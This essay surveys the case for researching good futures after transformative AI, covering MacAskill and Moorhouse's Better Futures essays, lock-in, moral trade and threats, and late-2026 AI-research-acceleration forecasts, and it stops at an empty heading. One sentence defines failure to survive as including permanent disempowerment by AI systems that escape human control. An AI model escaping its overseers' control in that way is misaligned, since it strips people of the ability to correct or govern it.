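# Good long-term futures after transformative AI, and the case for studying them early

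## What does it mean to ask for a good future after transformative AI?

Researchers who study good futures after transformative AI ask what humanity should aim for once AI has changed society, assuming humanity survives the change. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Philosophers have argued about the ideal society since Plato, but the suggestion that people should work on the question now, before the technology arrives, is newer. Much of the writing in favour of that suggestion comes from a small group around the philosopher William MacAskill and Forethought, the research organisation where he works.

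MacAskill starts by complaining that AI companies have a goal but no picture of what comes after it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes career advice and a podcast, he noted that many firms say they want to build AI as good as humans, and asked what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He added that even as a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what the answer is.

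### Terms

"Transformative" describes an AI system's effects, so a system could be transformative without being smarter than people. Software that did most office work cheaply, as well as a competent clerk, would probably qualify. *Superintelligence* is a much stronger notion. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill uses it for AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster isn't superintelligent in this sense, because it can only play chess.

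An *intelligence explosion* is very rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. For example, one model might halve the time its developers need to build the next, and that model might halve the time again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when this loop runs without humans. Its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 warns that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

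MacAskill conveys what an explosion might be like by asking people to imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, while humans still think at their usual speed. The Manhattan Project would then start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day instead of thirteen. Not everything would accelerate. Drug trials would still need human volunteers and regulators, and a proper study of how childhood diet affects lifespan would still take about seventy years. Governments would probably stay slow too, which is what worries him. He also told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, do not share many of his views on this.

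A *trajectory* is the course of civilisation over the long run, including how good it is at each stage. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) suggests picturing it as a collection of graphs, each plotting something that matters, such as wealth or happiness, over time. A history in which slavery ended and one in which it never did are different trajectories, even if they last equally long.

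A *near-best future* has most of the value that the best feasible future would have. Authors define "most" differently, which matters when they give numerical estimates. MacAskill points out in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that people who picture a utopia tend to describe a society like their own, without its most obvious flaws and with plenty of what they already want. He thinks this "common-sense utopia" might capture only a small part of the value that was possible. A rich, peaceful world could, for example, run on the labour of digital minds without anyone ever finding out whether those minds suffer.

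*Path-dependence* means that later outcomes depend on earlier choices or accidents. Beckstead's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which happened to suit typewriters. Many people learned it, and now it is hard to switch, even if another layout would be better. *Lock-in* is the extreme case, in which some feature of civilisation, such as its values or rulers, has become almost impossible to change. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Most of the damage in this example happens when the regime takes over.

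### Survival, quality and what anyone can do

Discussions of the long-term future often conflate three questions: whether humanity will survive, how good the future will be if it does, and what anyone can do now to make that future better.

In this literature, survival means more than avoiding extinction. MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment, for instance by AI systems that escape human control, as a failure to survive. His launch note for the series, Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, also counts anything that soon locks humanity into a future of almost no value. The older term *existential risk* makes the distinction between survival and flourishing even less clear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it to include the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so the surveillance state above counts as an existential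 catastrophe even though people go on living in it.

How good the future is if humanity survives is a separate question from whether it survives. Deflecting an asteroid keeps people alive but does nothing directly about how they treat each other afterwards. Survival is compatible with anything from a pleasant but mediocre civilisation to one that contains astronomical amounts of suffering.

The writers cited here try to assume as little as they can about whose standard of "good" applies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever people care about and want in the world. MacAskill often writes as if there were objective facts about value, but says that readers who doubt this can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. He also doesn't claim that people must always maximise the good, whatever the means or the sacrifice. Beckstead likewise considers only how good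 the consequences are and leaves aside how much the present generation owes its descendants. This approach is compatible with many moral views, but it postpones the hard problem that people who reflect carefully may still end up wanting different things.

Even if a problem is enormous, there may be nothing anyone can do about it. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his own programme, which is why he claims only that improving the future is "in the same ballpark" of priority as securing it.

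### Where the idea came from

Bostrom had argued that anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind should mainly try to reduce existential risk, because the future could be so large and so good. Beckstead agreed about the future's potential size but drew a broader conclusion. He argued, roughly, that humanity may last for millions, billions or trillions of years, and that if it does, the expected value of its future (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) is astronomically great. He also held that some present actions can shift humanity's trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and he would count making the future one millionth better. So from a global point of view, the effect on the trajectory matters most, and preventing extinction is only one way of having such an effect.

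Beckstead distinguished *trajectory changes* from two more familiar benefits. Curing a child's blindness has *proximate* benefits for the child and the family. It may also speed up development a little, much as Thomas Edison brought forward a light bulb that someone else would have invented later. A trajectory change alters where things go as well as how fast they get there. His example was the US Constitution, which was written by a specific set of men, could easily have been different, and is now difficult to amend. He did not have great confidence in his thesis, and he doubted that people could identify useful small trajectory changes in advance, since nobody could have predicted the influence of Jesus's life. He suggested broad measures such as better education and better political systems.

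Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether humanity's potential has been destroyed if a totalitarian regime leaves it a slight chance of escape. To handle such cases, they proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that loses a large fraction of expected value, which allows for degrees. They called the opposite, an event after which expected value is much higher than before, a *eucatastrophe*, a word borrowed from J. R. R. Tolkien. The origin of life may have been one. *Existential hope* is the chance of such an event. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves later asked how useful the notion of a eucatastrophe would be in practice. The Foresight Institute, which runs a programme on existential hope, has used the term much more loosely, for possible inventions such as safe fusion energy.

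MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) introduced many readers to the distinction between survival and trajectory. *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* (Skoglund and elteerkers, 2023) sets out the book's test for attempts to influence the long term: how much difference the change makes (significance), how long the difference lasts (persistence), and whether it would have happened anyway (contingency). It also summarises Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which treats the value of civilisation at each moment as a curve. Actions can shift the whole curve earlier, compress it so that everything happens faster, raise it by a fixed amount, or multiply it, for instance by making every future moment 1% more valuable.

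On 3 August 2025, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse released Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), five essays and a supplement that argue for improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill's essay on viatopia followed on 7 January 2026. Viatopia is his word for a halfway stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In April, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, devoted a week to the series and invited critiques, as Tremlett (2026) announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week*.

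The expected timing changed a good deal between the thesis and the essays. Beckstead wrote about the coming millions of years without a particular deadline in mind. MacAskill once argued in print that it would be very surprising to live at the crucial moment of history, but he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within a few years.

### AI research and AI forecasts in late 2026

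There is fairly good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and some of it comes from outside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, a leading developer, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. However, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development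 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) relays the caveat that part of the rise may not reflect better models, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The pretraining researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every idea they identified as central. For its successor,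 GPT-6.2 Astra, some described working ideas out in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant.

A test by the research group Epoch AI also found agents weak on ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) examined whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early version of the test covered only one technique, but the result fits OpenAI researchers' description of agents doing more and more of the labour while people still supply most of the central ideas.

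Forecasts vary widely. Most concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and much of the disagreement comes from what each forecaster means by it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, notes that Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* of 8 October predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he had thought it might be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, use a narrower milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date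 for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The slow forecasts deserve as much attention. Lee compares these dates with the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median date for AGI is 2050. The panel's definition is demanding, since AI must beat professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, as the institute explains in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an October 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on the full automation of all occupations only by 2116, as ViveUSA recounts in *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra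 celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 52.4% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. But accurate forecasts of capabilities over eighteen months do not show that society will be transformed. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether it will be depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology changes over the long run. They recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 extrapolated from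 the growth of coal extraction and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

If transformative AI arrives around 2028, someone who starts researching good futures now has perhaps two years before AI transforms the conditions of the work, compared with most of a career if it arrives in 2050.

### The argument for early research

The case for starting early combines claims from the *Better Futures* series, the viatopia essay and MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours. Supporters want to *front-load* the research, doing a larger share of it before transformative AI arrives. Opponents would rather *defer*, leaving the question to be answered later, usually with help from more capable AI. MacAskill himself thinks deferring is right for many, but not all, of the problems that an intelligence explosion would bring. The supporters' argument, in outline, runs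 as follows.

1. Good futures are not the default. A civilisation that survives the arrival of transformative AI will probably fall far short of a near-best future unless people deliberately steer towards one.
2. Early choices last. Some decisions from the period around the transition, for instance about who holds power or what values AI systems have, will go on affecting how good the future is over the very long run.
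3. People can judge direction. Without knowing what the best future looks like, they can still tell, better than chance, whether some of these choices lead towards it or away from it.
4. Some of the work cannot wait. Certain lasting choices will come up before AI can give advice on them that people have good reason to trust, or too soon afterwards for anyone to act on it.
5. Therefore, people should do some of the research on good futures now, before transformative AI arrives.

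## Would a civilisation that survives reach a very good future by default?

The case for early research begins with the claim that good futures are not the default, which comes from two essays by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that only a narrow range of possible futures would be very good. In *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* collection, they ask whether people would reach one anyway. They compare the problem to sailing for an uninhabited island. The crew may get there because the island is big and close, because the ship steers well, or because the few sailors who care about the island can take a small boat.

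Both essays measure a future against the *best feasible future*, one so good that things would go that well in only one case out of ten thousand. A near-best future, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of that value, and a *mostly-great* future has at least 50%. On this scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

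Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people are all wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, and at peace, on a restored Earth with very little animal suffering. If that future is worth less than half of the best feasible one on this measure, then a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction is better, as an outcome, than having the common-sense utopia for certain, though it might still be wrong to gamble with everyone's lives. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the first essay, they admit that intuition strongly favours a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best case and a 90% chance of extinction. They think the intuition is mistaken, so their arguments need to be strong.

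### Mistakes that nobody notices

Since the rise of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid hereditary ranks. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute these arrangements to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and say that the wrong was often far from obvious at the time, even to the victims. The claim about victims hardly fits slavery, since slaves rebelled repeatedly, but many slave owners did not see that it was wrong.

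They think the present is no exception. Tens of billions of animals live miserable lives on factory farms every year, and that suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries. People who don't care about animals usually see some other disaster. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, many religious believers to most of humanity following the wrong faith, and socialists to extreme inequality. These complaints contradict each other, but the essay's argument depends only on the weaker point that on almost any moral view, a society can go badly wrong while most of its members feel fine about it.

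Wealth may fix the worst of this, since a rich society can afford meat grown without animals and doesn't need slaves. The essay therefore concentrates on errors that could persist even when everyone is rich and gets most of what they want.

Digital minds are the clearest case of how a civilisation could survive without reaching a very good future. If people can own them like any other software, a civilisation could treat most of its inhabitants far worse than it needed to, and the owners would have little reason to notice. Giving digital minds the vote is also risky, because if they multiply faster than humans, they will soon outvote us. That would be a disaster if human values are especially important.

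The first wave of space settlers may claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. A rule of first come, first served could give most of them to whoever was greediest. Equal shares for everyone alive at the time would avoid that, but many shares would go to people who waste them or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, while other people would see an empty galaxy as a missed opportunity.

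Even a kind civilisation could create a bad future. Today, theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice, since health and friends make people happier and also give them what they want. A civilisation that can design minds from scratch would have to choose between these theories. It might fill the galaxy with blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody, which would be close to ideal if pleasure is all that matters, but close to worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. It would also have to choose how many beings to create, since some theories favour a vast population of modestly happy beings and others a small population of very happy ones.

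Moorhouse and MacAskill give no probabilities for these mistakes. Their examples show that many important choices have no safe option that every reasonable moral view would accept. The conclusion that most futures lose most of their value also requires an assumption about how the mistakes combine.

### Value as a product of factors

Suppose the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as how well it handles digital minds, space and population, each scored between 0 and 1. One score near zero then makes the whole product near zero, however high the others are. Many small faults can also greatly reduce the value. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) gives the example of ten factors at 0.9 each, which have a product of only 0.35.

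Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a case in which a future's score is the product of five independent factors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034. They compare these scores with a best feasible future of about 0.48, which is the score at the 99.9th percentile. Elsewhere they set the cut-off at the 99.99th percentile, where the score is about 0.64. With that cut-off, the average future is worth about 5% of the best feasible one.

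With ten factors, the average score depends heavily on whether the factors are independent. If they are, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so the average score is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Suppose instead that all ten factors always take the same value *u*, perhaps because a wise society gets everything right and a foolish one gets everything wrong. The score is then *u*¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of *u* between 0 and 1. That is about 93 times higher, though each factor has the same distribution in both cases.

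| Ten factors, each uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent | All take the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1/1024 (about 0.001) | 1/11 (about 0.09) |
| Median score | about 0.00006 | 1/1024 (about 0.001) |
| Best feasible future (99.99th percentile) | about 0.11 | about 0.999 |
| Chance of a mostly-great future | about 1 in 1,200 | about 1 in 15 |

In the model, the typical future is poor whether the factors are independent or move together. But when they move together, a small number of excellent futures make the average much higher. Real factors are probably partly correlated. A society that reasons carefully about animals will probably reason more carefully about digital minds too, though it could still have a blind spot.

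The number of factors is also arbitrary. If someone splits "treatment of digital minds" into "their rights" and "their happiness" and scores each independently, the calculated average value of the future halves, although nothing in the world has changed.

The result depends even more on the choice to multiply the scores. If the value of the future were the average of the ten independent scores instead of their product, the typical future would have about 60% of the value of the best feasible one, and would count as mostly great. To support multiplying, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best lives. This seems right, but an ordinary life still has considerable value. The example shows that one fault can do a lot of damage,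 but not that it can remove almost all the value.

The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because a product of positive factors can never fall below zero. A civilisation that spread wild animal suffering or tortured digital minds across thousands of star systems could easily be worse than nothing. Allowing negative scores doesn't fix this, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a society that was cruel in two ways would score well. With only positive scores, a larger or more powerful civilisation always counts as at least a little better, even if it treats its inhabitants so badly that growth makes things worse. MacAskill says in his introduction to the series that he chose to focus on making good futures better, and that he takes the risk of astronomical suffering seriously. In draft work he gives bads like suffering roughly four to ten times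 the weight of goods like happiness.

### Which moral views make the target narrow?

In another argument, which doesn't rely on the toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views into *fussy* ones, on which few likely futures come close to the best, and *easygoing* ones, on which many do.

Total utilitarianism, on which the value of the world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is fussy. Value on this view is *unbounded*, meaning it has no upper limit, and *linear* at large scales, meaning twice the resources can produce twice the value. By the essay's count, humanity could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of matter and energy probably create far more wellbeing than others. In one preliminary survey that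 the essay cites, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds unlike ours might be capable of much greater wellbeing.

On a linear view of value, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will think this conclusion is mistaken. The natural fix is to treat value as *bounded*, so that it levels off towards a ceiling as good things accumulate.

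The repair works only if the ceiling applies to the *difference* humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, the view becomes linear again for practical purposes. The universe is enormous and may contain many other civilisations, so whatever humans do moves the total only a tiny distance along the curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a tiny distance.

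The next question is how to count bad things. Let *g* and *b* be the amounts of good and bad in a future, measured in star systems, and let *f* be a function that levels off at a ceiling. One option is to count good and bad separately, so that value is *f*(*g*) − *f*(*b*). Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and a civilisation spreads over 10²² stars, with everything wonderful except for one part in 10²². The bad part adds up to one star system, which subtracts at least half of the ceiling, so the future isn't even mostly great. On this view, a mostly-great future requires eliminating almost every last bit of suffering.

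The other option is to subtract first, so that value is *f*(*g* − *b*). The bad star system then hardly matters, and the target is wide. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is easygoing, but object that it lets a tiny change make a huge difference to a future's value. If a million galaxies of misery exactly offset some number of happy galaxies, the total is zero, and adding one happy star system makes the future mostly great. Also, if there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, which may make extinction seem preferable.

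In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a reader suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. Adding one happy galaxy to countless others would then barely change the result. A co-author agreed that this avoids the tipping problem and said the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version. He still thought it would probably favour near-term extinction. This approach too has to look only at the difference humanity makes.

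These problems are serious but not decisive. As the summary mentions, impossibility theorems show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious. If every theory has some counterintuitive implication, having one is a weak reason to reject the easygoing theories, especially when the linear alternative implies that a one-in-100,000 gamble is better than common-sense utopia.

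The argument also leaves out many moral views. To put a number on each future, Moorhouse and MacAskill have to assume that a moral view can rank every possible pair of gambles. They call this a very substantive assumption and suspect that most people's values don't work like that. Someone may just want their family and friends to live well in a world without horrors. A liberal may think what matters is that people can live the lives they choose. On views like these, wealth and freedom could be enough, and the first step of the argument for early research would fail, or at least be much weaker. But the liberal has to consider who counts as a person, because a society that owns a trillion digital minds isn't free if those minds are people, even if its humans are free.

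### When people are unsure which view is right

People who are unsure which of these views is right have to weigh them against each other. In one of the essay's examples, someone gives equal credence to three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia narrowly counts as mostly great. But this method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it doesn't. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Under this method, their discovery would have cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it was. That would be absurd, because the unbounded view is one on which the size of the universe matters.

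They prefer two other methods. One rescales each view so that all the views' values vary by the same amount across possible futures, and the other compares the views in pairs by looking for cases on which they agree. Both give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures, so again only a narrow range of futures counts as very good.

The methods lead to very different recommendations. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, which gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and 5% chances each of eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious one, which gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. On the simple average, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. Equalising the variation puts the cautious plan slightly ahead, while comparing in pairs puts the ambitious plan far ahead. Because the methods diverge this much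 over a 10% chance of dystopia, they are not yet much of a guide, and the essay draws only tentative conclusions from them. A footnote also allows for an argument in the opposite direction. Supporters of unbounded views might want most of their influence in possible worlds where far more value is within reach than in this one, which would leave those views with very little influence here.

### Would people come to want what is best?

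People can hit a small target if they aim well. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but airliners are common because engineers set out to build them. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether people might reach a very good future in the same way, by aiming for it.

A surviving civilisation might reach a very good future even if nobody aims for one. Very few people ever tried to make the whole world rich, but trade among people who wanted money for themselves made it much richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would also produce a very good future, because too much of what matters may benefit nobody who is around to pay for it. For example, self-interested people have little reason to create additional happy lives and may have a reason to create miserable digital servants.

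A more hopeful possibility is that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. They would have to want what is best, whatever it turns out to be. If this kind of convergence were likely, even a world dictator might create a mostly-great future after enough reflection. A surprising number of the essay's early readers believed this.

The moral agreement that optimists can point to today may not last. Nearly everyone is in favour of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and people may disagree once they have plenty of both and have to decide what to use them for. People also conform under pressure. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The essay adds that people have so far done very little moral reflection,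 so their differences could grow as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Moral progress is another source of hope, since slavery is illegal almost everywhere and even dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. But we would expect modern people to see history as progress, because they judge it by modern values. If Germany had won the Second World War, the winners might now believe that they had made moral progress too. Much of the real progress also happened because oppressed groups protested and went on strike, but chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

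Advanced AI might help by giving everyone better arguments and correcting their factual mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this seriously, because much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts. But people choose their advisers. A politician hires staff who share the party's outlook and asks them how to win, not whether the party is fundamentally wrong. And people who do ask may not like the answer. For example, someone might still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that, after a million years of reflection, they would spend the money on strangers.

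Wealth might make people more generous, since one person can enjoy only so many houses. To cast doubt on this, the essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could draw from their fortunes. This is weak evidence because they reinvest most of that income, and a footnote estimates that their giving is perhaps 20% to 50% of what they actually spend. The stronger objection is that selfish or ideological wishes can also be endless, since a person could want ten thousand blissful copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rival has.

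Altruists could also come to own more in the long run, because people who care about the distant future save more. But patient savers may have the wrong goals, and the big decisions may come before altruists' savings have had time to grow.

The essay's main argument is meant to apply whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they will probably strike most people as weird, and people may refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. If there are none, nothing would lead everyone to the same view on reflection. Even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them with the fewest resources, and because so few possible futures are very good, near agreement isn't enough. The argument seems stronger for the case without objective truths. Past generations would have found many present moral beliefs weird,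 yet people came to accept them. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think convergence is more likely if there are objective truths, though far from guaranteed.

### Trade and threats

Perhaps only a minority needs to aim for a very good future, because they could trade with everyone else to get it. A rich collector who loves Roman coins can buy most of the ones with Julius Caesar's portrait, because their owners would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons, which philosophers call *moral trade*. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, he can agree to recycle if she stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

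On a cosmic scale, the gains from trade could be huge. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. A civilisation could also use the same resources to satisfy two views, for example by creating beings who are both very happy and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. This route requires institutions that let minorities bargain, and power must be spread widely enough that someone with the right view has some.

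Trade works badly between people who want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that worship different gods can offer each other less than either can offer an environmentalist. If the correct view is linear, its supporters will want as many galaxies as they can get, and so will everyone else with linear preferences. The essay guesses that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences at the time of the bargain, they would make up about one in 100 of those with roughly linear preferences. Without a good compromise, a one per cent share of the resources produces about one per cent of the value.

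Threats are worse, because they exploit people's moral concern. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, but if he gives in, the resources go to something he thinks worthless and other people learn that threats work. Those with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, and so lose the most.

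How much damage this would do depends on how heavily suffering counts. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats in the worst way possible, and good and bad counted equally, the value of the future would fall by only two percentage points. With MacAskill's weighting, where bad counts four to ten times as much as good, it would fall by five to eleven points. If bad counted a hundred times as much, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing. Laws against extortion help today, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system could define every value-destroying threat, or that all parties would accept one that did. They say they haven't studied threats in depth, and there is very little public writing on the subject, partly because publicising it could make threats more likely.

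They then combine trade and threats with the types of moral view described above. This is roughly their verdict on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future:

| If the correct view is… | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods first, bads not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, bads subtracted first, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Much more hopeful |
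| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Much more hopeful |
| Unbounded and linear, bads not much heavier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless it combines well with other views | Unlikely |
| Unbounded and linear, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The right-hand column seems too favourable to the view that counts goods and bads separately. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, on that view one star system's worth of suffering is enough to spoil a civilisation of 10²² stars, and suffering on that scale could have many causes besides threats.

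In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to around 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after closer study. These figures are his overall judgement, not the result of a calculation. They depend mostly on unresolved questions in ethics, so another careful person could reasonably reach a much higher or lower estimate.

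### If value is so fragile, where should people direct their effort?

An objection credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, in the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, grants that a very good future is fragile but argues that this counts against the programme. If the future loses almost all its value unless a great many factors go right, most of them will still be wrong after any realistic effort. Multiplying the future's value by ten might only raise it from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. There is far more to gain in worlds that are not fragile, where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth lead people to get most things right. In those worlds, the priority is to stop anything that would prevent this success, such as a permanent dictatorship under someone with crazy ideas.

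One of the essay's authors replied that the value of getting one factor right depends on how many factors there are. With five independent factors that average one half, getting one completely right raises the average future from 1/32 to 1/16, a gain of about three percentage points. With a hundred factors, the gain is practically zero. He added that a society may already have got all but one of the factors right, and that some actions improve many factors together. If each of ten factors goes from 0.5 to 0.6, their product rises about sixfold, though only from 0.001 to 0.006.

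He also accepted much of the objection. He agreed that worlds where the target is easy to hit deserve more attention if it is easy because future people will come to see and want what is best. He did not agree if it is easy only because value is bounded. In that case, one has to compare the stakes on bounded and unbounded views, and it would be a mistake to treat 100% of the possible value as equally important on both.

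*Convergence and Compromise* makes a version of the same argument to readers who conclude that they should seize as much power as they can for their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a world where nobody's values converge, and a person who starts with a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold. That person would add only about a millionth of the value they could achieve with total control. If many different kinds of beings would converge under good conditions, far more value is at stake, and an ordinary person could probably do more good by protecting those conditions.

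## Can choices made in the coming decades shape the far future?

If a very good future won't come by default, people have a reason to act early only if what they do now still matters much later. Most actions have no foreseeable effects that far ahead. A farmer who moved a fence in the year 900 may have started a feud, but he couldn't have predicted any effect on how well people live today. Critics expect the effects of almost everything people do this century to "wash out" in the same way over long enough periods.

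MacAskill replies to them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). As in *What We Owe the Future*, he looks for lasting changes that might not have happened anyway. In this paper, the changes must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and affect how good we should expect even the very distant future to be.

He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. An event locks in a feature of civilisation if people had good reason to be uncertain about the feature's long-run form beforehand, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This is looser than requiring the feature to be almost impossible to change. If either the US or China came to dominate the world, its government might change beyond recognition over the next thousand years, but the long-run possibilities could still depend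 on which country it was. The definition also covers a dictator who could change his mind but never does. However, it leaves no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence.

MacAskill accepts that history has kept changing so far, but compares it to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, their successors wanted different things, or wars, inventions and disasters upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could weaken all of these causes.

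To last for millions of years, a regime would need its risk of collapse to become very low and keep falling. A regime with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year would already be remarkably stable, but its chance of surviving 10,000 years would be only about 1 in 22,000.

### An AI that enforces a constitution

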